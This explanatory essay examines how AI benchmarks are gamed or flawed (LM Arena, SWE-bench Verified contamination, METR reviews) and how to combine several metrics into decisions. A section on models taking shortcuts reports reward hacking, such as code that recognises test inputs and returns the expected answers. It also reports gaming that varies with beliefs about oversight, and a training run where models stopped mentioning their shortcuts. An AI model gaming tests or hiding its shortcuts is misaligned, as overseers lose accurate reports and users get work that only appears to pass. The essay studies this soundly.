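Arena's *Our response* says that all developers may test several versions before release, subject to the constraints of Arena's system, and promises to state this explicitly. It also says that the bias from picking the best score "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. This is right about luck, since a model that launches with a lucky 20 points based on 2,000 votes should keep only about 10 of them after 2,000 new votes and 2 after 18,000. But most of the publicity probably comes at launch, and Arena used to announce a model once it had 2,000 votes counted from the start of testing, including the lucky ones. For developers that had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena promised to mark the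 score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

The operator also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a company that can enter dozens of models and publish the best still has an incentive to game the ranking.

Testing on the site also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. To measure the effect of training on this data, they trained versions of a model with different shares of examples from the site. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a separate test that closely tracks the site's ranking, but the model improved little on other tasks. The experiment shows that a developer could raise its rank this way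 without building a better general model, though not that any company did so.

In April 2025, Meta's Maverick model, part of the Llama 4 family, rose to second place, which puzzled users who didn't find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says the reason may be that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the public one. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a later interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Buyers who chose Llama 4 for its scores would therefore have relied on results from several models, at least one of which was not publicly available.

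How much Meta gained from its 27 private versions remains an inference, since Singh and colleagues had no access to their scores.

Branford and Kraft also accuse OpenAI of gaming FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems made by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but neither organisation disclosed this until OpenAI announced impressive results on it in December 2024. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. The arrangement was a serious conflict of interest and gave outsiders good reason to distrust the score. OpenAI had an opportunity to game the benchmark, but nobody has shown that it trained on the problems.

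### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

Bad tests and leaked answers can ruin a benchmark even if nobody tries to cheat. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard measure of how well AI models write software, had both problems.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws its problems from 12 public software projects written in Python. Each problem is based on a fault or request that a user reported and a programmer later resolved. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The fix is then run against two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the fix works, while the second checks that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if its fix passes every test.

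Many of the original SWE-bench tests turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had experienced programmers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each. It kept 500 and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted their scores on it whenever they released a model.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It selected 138 problems, or 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers examine each one.

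Auditors found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems they examined (59.4%). In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the problem description, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests required extra features. One of these problems described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for three faults. The last seven had other defects.

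OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a model had trouble with, and unfair problems are bound to be common among those, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems are 16.4% of all 500, which is still well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI once estimated, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. That page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If all 82 are impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer could score at most 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

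Some models knew relevant details that the problem descriptions didn't clearly state. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, a detail from the project's public release notes.

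OpenAI then checked for contamination more widely. For every problem, GPT-5 questioned three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns to try to draw out details they could have learned only in training. Because GPT-5 could see the official solution, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a problem's reference number, and its answer included the line numbers of the change.

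This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but does not estimate how much this affected the overall score.

OpenAI's audit contains no evidence of deliberate gaming, such as a developer adding the solutions to its training data on purpose, or finding them there and leaving them in to raise the score. The problems and their solutions are in public code collections that many developers use for training, so a company could contaminate its model by accident and would have to work to avoid doing so. Branford and Kraft report a common assumption that developers choose training examples that closely resemble the benchmark's problems, but that is also an inference.

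The flawed tests lowered scores and contamination raised them, and together these errors make the top of the ranking meaningless rather than cancelling out. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` passes the unfair test, even though a model that is better at programming fails it if it has never seen the answer. Once models have solved most of the fair problems, further gains come increasingly from memorization. OpenAI has moved to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which its probes found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

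### Code that passes tests but that people reject

Tests can also be too lenient. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the results of automated tests with the judgment of human reviewers in its *Research Update* (2025). The reviewers looked at one randomly chosen attempt by an AI agent at each task and asked whether the project could adopt the code without substantial extra work. They checked whether the main function worked, whether the agent had written adequate tests and documentation, and whether the code met the project's formatting and quality standards.

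The agents' code often worked but was not usable without changes. The comparison covered only 18 tasks from two large projects, and the summary *METR Research Update* advises against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

In a larger follow-up from March 2026, four experienced open-source developers reviewed 296 AI-written contributions to SWE-bench Verified problems. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests, according to the news site The Decoder. Many of these rejections were for failing to fix the underlying problem, not just for untidy code.

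METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) counted code that failed the tests as rejected without sending it to reviewers, on the grounds that earlier checks had removed most of the unfair tests. OpenAI's audit, published about two weeks before, makes that assumption look doubtful. If an agent passed the tests on 80 of 100 problems and reviewers would accept half of those solutions, METR's method would give an acceptance rate of 40%. If the tests had wrongly failed five good solutions, the true rate would be 45%. The finding about code that passed is unaffected, because people reviewed that code directly.

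There are other reasons not to read the result as a limit on what AI can do. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* notes that the agents could not revise their work after criticism, whereas human programmers normally can. The study also predates the models of late 2026. But it shows that a buyer who read a score on this benchmark as the share of usable solutions would have been far too optimistic.

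Neither METR study is evidence of gaming by developers. The tests covered only part of what makes code acceptable, so a model could pass them and still fall short even if no one had tuned it to the benchmark. Other benchmarks can be exploited outright. In April 2026, researchers at Berkeley reported that it was possible to score highly on eight benchmarks for AI agents without solving the tasks. Their finding does not establish whether anyone had used these weaknesses to inflate a published score.

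### Models that take shortcuts

An AI model can also game a metric when its developer hasn't told it to. When this happens in training, researchers usually call it reward hacking, because the model gets the reward for a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model that has to make a program pass its tests might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

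Researchers can often observe gaming directly because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some mention the shortcut they are about to take. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 detected many cases of cheating during METR's evaluation.

It is harder to tell whether a model intends to cheat, but some experiments bear on the question. *Why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro, a language model, gamed a task depended partly on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether partial success would earn points. This suggests that the model's gaming adapts to circumstances rather than being a crude habit. It also makes testing harder, since a model may behave better when it believes that someone is checking.

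Reading a model's reasoning is useful only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model does, and training can change that. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to the safety of its Gemini 4 Argon model. For a fuller report on the same model, Google analysed a small training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. A model under such pressure can take fewer shortcuts or just not write about them.

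Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Over the same period, features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who used the frequency of those terms as a metric would have wrongly concluded that reward hacking was declining.

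These figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose in line with the suspicious features, to 126. The shortcuts it didn't mention would then have quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end, even though the vocabulary had declined much more than the mentions did.

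Google also had a comparable run from after it hid the model's reasoning, and in that run the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, rather than continued training. But this compares only two runs, and the one that put pressure on the reasoning was small and not part of any model Google released, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

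Training pressure on a model's reasoning rewards the model for leaving out incriminating words, so the omission can be explained without assuming that the model set out to deceive its developers.

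## How should several metrics be chosen and combined into a decision?

The eye clinic that met its target for new appointments would have looked much worse if officials had also counted the follow-ups it cancelled. Thomas and Uminsky conclude from such failures that organisations should use a slate of metrics and resist reducing it to a single score. The number of people a technology company hires from under-represented groups, for example, is a poor measure of how it treats them. Promotion and retention rates would help, as would the number of harassment victims the company has silenced with non-disclosure agreements.

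Thomas and Uminsky also want organisations to collect first-hand accounts, because nobody can foresee everything that users will experience or which metrics would capture it. They want the people most affected by a system to help design its metrics from the start. Outside audits would also help, since auditors who checked waiting lists at English hospitals found errors that nobody could have found from the hospitals' own figures.

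The advice is sensible, but Thomas and Uminsky support it mainly with examples of what goes wrong without it. They don't test it on organisations that adopted it, and they don't say which metrics to include in the slate or what to do when the metrics disagree.

### Choosing metrics by looking for ways to fail

A department can start by writing down the goal, then list the ways a system could score well and still miss it, and add a metric that would reveal each one. For the benefit tool, the goal might be that everyone who qualifies gets the right amount on time and nobody else gets an award. Suppose the supplier advertises 92% accuracy and an average decision time of two days.

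| How the tool could still fail | Metric that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| It refuses many eligible people | False negative rate against the reference standard |
| Its errors fall mostly on one group | Both error rates for each group |
| It decides quickly, but people wait for their money | Share of eligible claimants who receive the right amount within 60 days |
| It gives different answers to the same claim | Share of claims it decides correctly every time when testers resubmit them with trivial changes |
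| It passes work to staff | Total cost per claim, including reviews and appeals |
| It passes work to claimants | Hours they spend, documents they have to supply, and share of claims they abandon |

The last two rows matter because a supplier can cut the costs it reports by moving work elsewhere. Suppose a tool costs £5 a claim and a caseworker costs £40. If the tool sends 30% of claims to a caseworker, the average cost rises to £17 a claim, before appeals. If the tool also makes each claimant spend an extra hour uploading documents, 100,000 claims take 100,000 hours of unpaid time that doesn't appear in any departmental budget. Claimants and caseworkers are more likely than managers to think of problems like these, which is a practical reason to involve them early.

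Some failures also take longer to appear than others. Thomas and Uminsky mention SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company that measured performance over three time horizons. The benefits department could likewise look at decision times each week, appeals after nine months, and claimants' debts after a year.

The same exercise could have caught the fault in the American algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues examined in 2019, which used healthcare costs as a proxy for health needs. Its developers might have asked how a system could predict costs perfectly and still choose the wrong patients. If they had thought of patients who are ill but get little care, they could have added a metric such as each group's average number of chronic illnesses among patients with the same score.

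Every metric takes time to collect and explain, so it is reasonable to stop adding metrics when no plausible value of the next one would change the decision.

### Reliability over repeated attempts

Reliability is easy to leave out, because a benchmark score usually reflects how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability with 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models attempted every question six times.

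The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which means 16 right answers out of 16. On this metric the same five models averaged 86%.

The stricter metric penalises occasional errors heavily. If a model gets a question right in five attempts out of six, four attempts drawn at random will include the failure two times in three. The question's consistency score therefore falls from 100% to 33%. Kelly and colleagues also multiply the scores of the four variants. These steps widen small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter metric.

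The top five models would have got all 16 answers right only about 60% of the time if their errors had been random. They did better because their errors tended to recur on the same questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. A department would need to handle these two kinds of error differently. If its tool always misreads a certain kind of payslip, caseworkers can take over those claims. For unpredictable errors, the department can run each claim several times and send it to a person when the results disagree.

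A claimant gets only one decision, so single-try accuracy still better predicts how many claimants will get a wrong one. At 97% accuracy, 300 in every 10,000 will, however consistent the tool is. The stricter metric matters more when a process needs many correct steps in a row, or when two people in the same circumstances have a right to the same answer.

The percentages probably understate how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had failed. The researchers also work for Google, which makes some of the models, and they used a Google model as the grader. When they had a rival company's model check the answers marked wrong, it rated only 3% of them as possibly right.

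Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try. If people's errors were random, someone with that accuracy would get 16 answers right in a row only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not give people the repeated test, so we can't tell from their study whether the models are less reliable than humans. A department that adds a reliability metric should also apply it to its caseworkers.

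In a larger pool of candidate questions, people were least accurate on mathematics and logic and most accurate on images, while the models showed the opposite pattern. Officials who list the ways a tool might fail should therefore not rely on their own sense of what is difficult.

### Averages, limits and judgment

Once the dashboard is complete, someone has to make a decision. Suppose two benefit tools have these scores, where 100 is the best possible on each scale.

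| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95 | 85 |
| Speed | 95 | 85 |
| Cost | 95 | 85 |
| Share of eligible people in a minority group who get an award | 60 | 85 |
| **Average** | **86.25** | **85** |
| **Lowest score** | **60** | **85** |

System A has the higher average score, but if the department requires at least 80 on every metric, A fails and B passes. A refuses four in ten of the eligible people in the minority group, and its speed and low cost make up for that in the average.

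A's lead also depends on the weights. A has the higher weighted average only if the last metric counts for less than two-sevenths of the total, or about 28.6%. A wins at an equal weight of 25%, but at 30% A's average falls to 84.5 and B wins. The choice between 25% and 30% would therefore decide the contract, though few officials could explain why one was right and not the other.

A weighted average also needs a common scale. To add days of delay to pounds, someone has to decide how many pounds each day is worth, and that choice works like a second set of weights.

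Sometimes the weights come from the data without anyone choosing them. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes on LM Arena. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and voters picked a winner for 79% of these even though the two replies often hardly differed. The overall ranking therefore reflects developers' needs more than most people's, and it includes some arbitrary votes.

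Jung and colleagues built an interface in which users choose how much each kind of prompt should count and see how the ranking changes. Ten practitioners tried it, too few to show whether people who set their own weights pick better models. A buyer can still try several reasonable sets of weights, and if the same system wins under all of them, the exact weights hardly matter.

A metric should have a minimum score if a poor result on it is unacceptable however well the system does on other metrics. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes minimum scores as the default rule for approving high-risk AI. An assessor would score each system from 0 to 100 on risk, conformity with its intended goals, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. The assessor would approve the system only if every score reached its minimum. Where human safety is at stake,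 the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to reach the minimum.

That last condition takes a lot of evidence. If a tool decides 81% of a sample of 400 claims correctly, the 95% margin of error is almost four points either way, so the department can't be confident that the tool meets the 80% minimum. At the same score, it would need a sample of about 6,000. Saparning's scheme is a blueprint. As written, it defines the risk score as the expected harm but approves systems with high scores, so the scale has to be reversed before the rule makes sense.

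Limits also ignore how far a score falls above or below them. With a limit of 80, a tool that scores 79 on one metric and 99 on the rest fails, while a tool that scores 80 on everything passes. The choice of limit matters as much as the choice of weights, since both systems in the table would pass at 60 and both would fail at 90. When several systems pass, the department needs another way to choose among them, such as the lowest cost. Saparning also allows other rules, including a weighted average for low-risk administrative systems and, for national security, an order of priority that puts control and good records first.

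Officials can also look at the whole dashboard and use their judgment. They may know something that no formula includes, perhaps that system A's low score comes from one misread form that the supplier can fix in a week. But they may also find a reason to choose the system they already preferred. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) write in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that the reasoning behind such decisions at large companies is seldom transparent and often varies widely between teams. A public body has particular reason to avoid this, because a losing supplier or a refused claimant may demand an explanation. It can set limits before the results arrive and let officials override them if they give written reasons.

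### Weights for a developer who responds to them

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why weighting each metric in an average by its importance can be wrong when a developer will work on whatever raises the score. The paper adapts Holmström and Milgrom's model of an employer who rewards a worker for several tasks.

The developer chooses how much effort to put into activities such as collecting training data. These amounts form a list, a. The resulting scores on the metrics, y, are

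y = Aa + ε.

The matrix A is a table of how much each activity raises each metric. The last term, ε, is random noise that averages zero. Its covariance matrix, Σ, shows the variance of each metric's noise and how much the noise in different metrics moves together. The effort costs the developer ½aᵀCa, where C describes how costly the activities are, alone and in combination, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

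The evaluator publishes a list of weights, v, so the overall score is vᵀy. The developer wants a high score but dislikes uncertainty, to a degree r. It therefore chooses a to maximise

vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv,

which is the expected score minus the cost of effort and a penalty for risk. At the maximum, the slope with respect to a is zero, so Aᵀv = Ca and the developer's best choice is a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv. The expected metrics are then Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. M measures how easily the metrics can improve, and its entry for a pair of metrics is large if the same cheap activity raises both. The developer's effort costs ½vᵀMv.

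Let w be the list of true values to society of one extra point on each metric. The total benefit, after subtracting the costs of effort and risk, is

W(v) = wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv.

Setting its slope to zero gives (M + rΣ)v = Mw, so the best weights are

**v\* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw.**

With a single metric, M is a number x and Σ is a number s, and the formula becomes v* = xw/(x + rs). Suppose x, w and r all equal 1. If the noise s is 0.25, the best weight is 0.8. If the noise is 4, the best weight is 0.2. If an evaluator ignored noise of 4 and used the full weight of 1, the total benefit would be −1.5, compared with 0.1 at the best weight and zero with no incentive.

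An evaluator may be able to reduce the noise instead of the weight. If all the noise came from reviewing too few claims, 16 times as many reviews would cut s from 4 to 0.25 and justify a weight of 0.8. But Σ also includes random variation in training, which extra reviews can't remove.

With two metrics, the formula can give more weight to the one that nobody values for its own sake. Suppose the public cares only about correct decisions, which the department can measure only with a noise of 4. The department can also measure how complete a file of evidence the tool gathers, with a noise of 0.25. So w is 1 for correct decisions and 0 for complete files. If r is 1, M has 1 for each metric and 0.5 for the pair, and the two kinds of noise are unrelated, the best weights are one-sixth for correct decisions and one-third for complete files. File completeness gets twice the weight because it is a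 clearer sign of work that also improves decisions.

This is right only while the connection lasts. If the developer finds an easy way to fill files with useless documents, A changes, and so does M. The department would then be rewarding the developer for gaming the metric with more weight.

Haupt and colleagues also examined the questions in OLMES, a collection of standard language-model benchmarks. They estimated each question's value from a survey asking 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to automate or help with. In a sample of 317 questions, each of the 52 mathematics questions did worse than at least one general-knowledge question on both counts. Noise also varied widely. HellaSwag, a test of completing short passages, had about three times as much noise as the exam-style questions of MMLU after adjusting for difficulty.

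They did not calculate the best weights for OLMES because they had only rough proxies for w, M and Σ and no value for r. Their measure of value leaves out consumers, students and safety, and they measured noise on models far smaller than current ones. For now, the formula is more useful for working out what an evaluator needs to find out than for producing exact weights.

### Why rankings over many tasks are unstable

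Benchmarks often combine dozens of tasks, and their designers hope that more variety will make the overall ranking more trustworthy. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) found a trade-off between this variety and the ranking's stability. They compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others use only the order of the models on each task and rank them by how often each beats another, so the scores don't need a common scale.

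In rankings of this second kind, adding a new model can change the order of the existing ones, even if their results stay the same. In an example by Zhang and Hardt, models X, Y and Z are compared on nine tasks before a fourth model, N, is added.

| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after N joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, N, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, N, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, N |

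At first X and Y tie with ten head-to-head wins each, and Z has seven. When N is added, X beats it on six tasks and Y beats it on all nine, so Y leads X by 19 wins to 16, even though X still beats Y on six of the nine tasks. (The paper prints 17 wins for X, an error that doesn't affect the order.)

A better counting method cannot remove this problem entirely. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about elections that Zhang and Hardt apply to benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. Suppose a method uses only the order of models on each task, works for every possible set of orders, does not let one task always decide the result, and always ranks X above Y when every task does. Then the order of X and Y must sometimes depend on other models. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) lists several voting methods that researchers have tried on benchmarks. One is the Borda count, which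 gives points for each place, and Arrow's theorem applies to it too.

Averaging can also change which tool ranks first when one test becomes noisier, even if the tools stay the same. Suppose one tool scores 90 on reading forms and 70 on calculating payments, and a rival scores 80 and 76. The first tool wins on average, 80 to 78. If half of the answer key for the form-reading test is then replaced with random yes-or-no answers, on which any tool would score about 50, the form-reading scores fall to 70 and 65. The first tool is still better at reading forms, but it now loses on average, 70 to 70.5, because the noise has halved its lead on that test.

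Zhang and Hardt searched for the noise that would most disrupt each of seven benchmarks that average scores across tasks. They measured diversity on a scale from 0, when every task ranks the models identically, to 1, when the rankings have nothing in common. The worst noise reversed the order of 54% of all pairs of models on OpenLLM, which has a diversity of 0.82, and 12% on SuperGLUE, which has a diversity of 0.13. Across the seven benchmarks and some artificial ones, instability rose almost linearly with diversity (correlation 0.96). The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, for benchmarks that use only the order of models, partly because some of their scores were missing.

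These are worst cases, and Zhang and Hardt understate the changes by calling them "irrelevant". The search could scramble up to about 99% of a task's answers, which nearly removes the task, and a buyer who drops a task should expect a different ranking. When the search had to leave at least half of every answer key intact, it reversed only 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM.

The trade-off between varied tasks and a stable ranking is hard to avoid, because a benchmark made of one task copied 100 times would be perfectly stable but no more informative than the single task. If a varied benchmark has an unstable ranking, different models do best on different tasks. A buyer then learns more from the results on the tasks closest to her needs than from the overall ranking.

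### Success metrics and guardrails

A department deciding whether to replace its current tool with a new version doesn't need a full ranking. Technology companies constantly make such decisions with A/B tests, in which they randomly give some users the new version and others the old one. Schultzberg and colleagues describe the rule used at Spotify, the music service where they work. It involves success metrics, which the company wants to improve, and guardrail metrics, which need not improve but must not fall below a set limit. In the rule's basic form, the company launches a change only if at least one success metric improves and no guardrail metric falls below its limit.

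Passing a guardrail requires evidence that any harm is within the accepted limit. For example, if the benefits department will accept a rise of up to one percentage point in the false negative rate, it has to show, at a chosen confidence level, that the rise is smaller than that. Failing to detect a rise is not enough, because the department may have tested too few claims to detect one.

Each added success metric raises the risk of a false positive, which means launching a version that improves nothing. If a department tests five independent success metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will appear to improve by luck 23% of the time. The department can correct for this by dividing the permitted rate, α, by the number of success metrics, S. Testing each of the five at 1% brings the overall risk below 5%.

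Guardrails need no such correction, because a version must pass all of them to launch. Adding a guardrail can never make a launch more likely, so each can be tested at the full 5% level. A version that breaches a guardrail therefore has at most a 5% chance of launching, however many other guardrails there are.

Extra guardrails do make the department more likely to reject a good version, because each one can fail by chance. A test's power is the probability that it detects what it should, and statisticians often aim for 80%. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that the whole decision keeps its intended power if every individual test has a power of at least 1 − β/(G + 1), where β is the acceptable risk of missing a good change (here 20%) and G is the number of guardrails. The table assumes independent guardrails and one success metric.

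| Guardrails | Chance that all hold for a harmless change, at 80% power each | Power each test needs | Cases needed, compared with one test at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 33% | 96.7% | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 11% | 98.2% | 2.3 times |

A department that adds ten guardrails as a precaution without enlarging the trial will reject nearly every improvement. Using twice as many cases, or slightly more, solves the problem. This is practical for a tool that handles thousands of claims a week but may not be for one that handles a few hundred a year.

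Spotify's full rule also requires that no metric show a significant deterioration and that the experiment pass quality checks, such as whether the two groups are the expected sizes. These conditions can't increase false positives, but they make it even harder for a good change to pass. If α₋ is the total false-alarm rate allowed for them, the permitted risk of a miss in each success or guardrail test falls to (β − α₋)/((1 − α₋)(G + 1)). With five guardrails and an α₋ of 1%, the power each test needs rises only from 96.7% to 96.8%.

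Schultzberg and colleagues tested the method in simulations with five success metrics, five guardrails and four further checks, all independent. A change that really was good passed 26% of the time without corrections, and 32% when they corrected only for false positives. With their full method it passed 86% of the time, above the target of 80%.

According to Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?*, the company rolls back 42% of experiments after a guardrail metric gets worse. Some of those changes may have been harmless, with the metric getting worse only by chance.

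The margin on a guardrail also allows small harms to add up over successive versions. If ten successive versions of the benefit tool each raised the false negative rate by just under one percentage point, all ten could pass, and the rate would end up almost ten points higher. To prevent this, the department can compare each new version's rate with the original rate as well as with the previous version's.

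## Do several metrics, secret tests or changing tests prevent gaming?

Judging a system on many metrics can help prevent gaming, because a supplier that can easily raise one metric may find it much harder to raise ten. How much this helps depends on how the evaluator combines the scores and whether a single trick can raise several of them at once.

### How many tasks a developer would have to train on

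Like Zhang and Hardt, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat tasks as voters and models as candidates in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* Training a model on a task's test questions then resembles bribing a voter to rank one candidate first. For every model on two leaderboards, they calculated the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train it on to move it into first place if all the other models stayed the same.

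The two leaderboards were BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 reasoning tasks and 4,507 models, and MMLU, with 57 exam subjects and 22 models. The table gives the number of tasks for the median model.

| How the leaderboard ranks models | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Head-to-head majority across tasks | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

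The mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged over all tasks. It is harder to game than a mean score because a larger winning margin does not raise it. Suppose a model scores 50% on each of 24 tasks and the leader averages 77%. Training on a task's questions raises the model's score there to 100%, which is 23 points above the leader's average and offsets most of the 27-point gap on another task. The developer can take first place by doing this for 13 tasks. Now suppose the leaderboard uses win rates, and the model beats 50% of its rivals on each task while the leader beats 95%. Coming first on a task puts the model at most five points above the leader's average, so the developer needs to train on 22 tasks.

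The number of tasks seems to matter less than the ranking rule. MMLU has more than twice as many tasks as BIG-Bench Hard, but when models are ranked by average score, the median developer would need only three more. This comparison is loose because the two leaderboards cover different models.

The medians also make both leaderboards look safer than they are. Most of the 4,507 models are far from first place, and their developers have little reason to try for it. Among the quarter of models with the best average scores, the median on BIG-Bench Hard falls to nine tasks under average scores and 18 under win rates. On MMLU, it falls to 6.5 under average scores and 21 under win rates.

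Gordienko and colleagues deliberately favour the developer by assuming that it can get a perfect score on every task it chooses without harming the model's performance on the others. Real training on leaked questions may work less well. But they also assume that training on one task never helps with another, and training a model on one kind of reasoning puzzle could well improve its performance on similar ones.

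Using many tasks makes gaming harder only if each extra task takes the developer more money or work. According to Gordienko and colleagues, training on more tasks is more expensive and easier to detect. But the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard contain only 5,761 questions in total, and MMLU has 14,042, so a developer willing to train on some of a public test can train on all of it with little extra money or work. The win rate probably protects better against a developer who has to work on each task separately, or whose training data happens to include a few of the tasks.

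When models are ranked by win rate, adding a new model can change the order of the existing ones, as the example of models X, Y and Z showed. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, originally ranked models by win rate. In 2025 its organisers used average scores instead for a new version, partly for this reason and partly because small changes in scores could move the win rates too much.

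The paper also proves that finding the smallest set of tasks to train on to game a leaderboard is NP-hard when the leaderboard uses win rates or the Borda count. Computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, which would stop a developer from finding the smallest set on some very large or awkward leaderboards. But this offers almost no protection on real ones. Gordienko and colleagues found the exact answer for every model on both leaderboards, and the whole analysis took at most two hours on a laptop. For the Borda count, a known fast method finds a set no larger than one and a half times the minimum plus one. A developer can also avoid the problem by training on every task.

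### Metrics that share an error

Adding metrics helps little if people can exploit them all in the same way. David Manheim's example in *Building less-flawed metrics* is a school system that tests more subjects to measure more of what pupils learn. If pupils cheat on tests, the extra tests are as misleading as the old ones, and they take more teaching time.

The benefits department could make the same mistake by judging a supplier on successful appeals, complaints and requests to reopen a case. These seemingly separate measures all depend on claimants getting in touch, so a supplier could improve its results on all three by hiding the contact page. A review of randomly chosen refusals would not have this weakness, even if it were less precise than any of the three measures.

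AI developers have tested the use of several metrics with reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Developers train another model to get high scores from a reward model, and that model often learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes.

An early study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), was encouraging. The researchers treated one large model's scores as the truth and trained five smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. In some experiments they made a quarter of the training labels wrong, to mimic disagreement between human raters. They then used the five models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each question. With the wrong labels, picking by the average score eventually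 lowered the true quality. Quality did not fall when they used the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement between the models. When they used the scores to train a model instead, these two rules reduced the problem but needed a small extra penalty for straying from the original model to prevent it.

Using the lowest score from several reward models is a good safeguard as long as at least one of them gives a bad answer a low score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found cases in which none did. It used preferences from real people, and found that ensembles did better when their members came from separately trained base models than when they shared one. On a summarising task, a larger evaluator model preferred the summary chosen by an ensemble with separate bases to the original model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble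 with a shared base and 85.3% for a typical single reward model.

Some exploits still earned high scores from every reward model in the ensemble. An assistant trained to be helpful began to write about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for overall quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy, presumably because leaving numbers out avoids getting them wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had pushed the model towards answers unlike any in the human data, on which all the reward models made the same errors.

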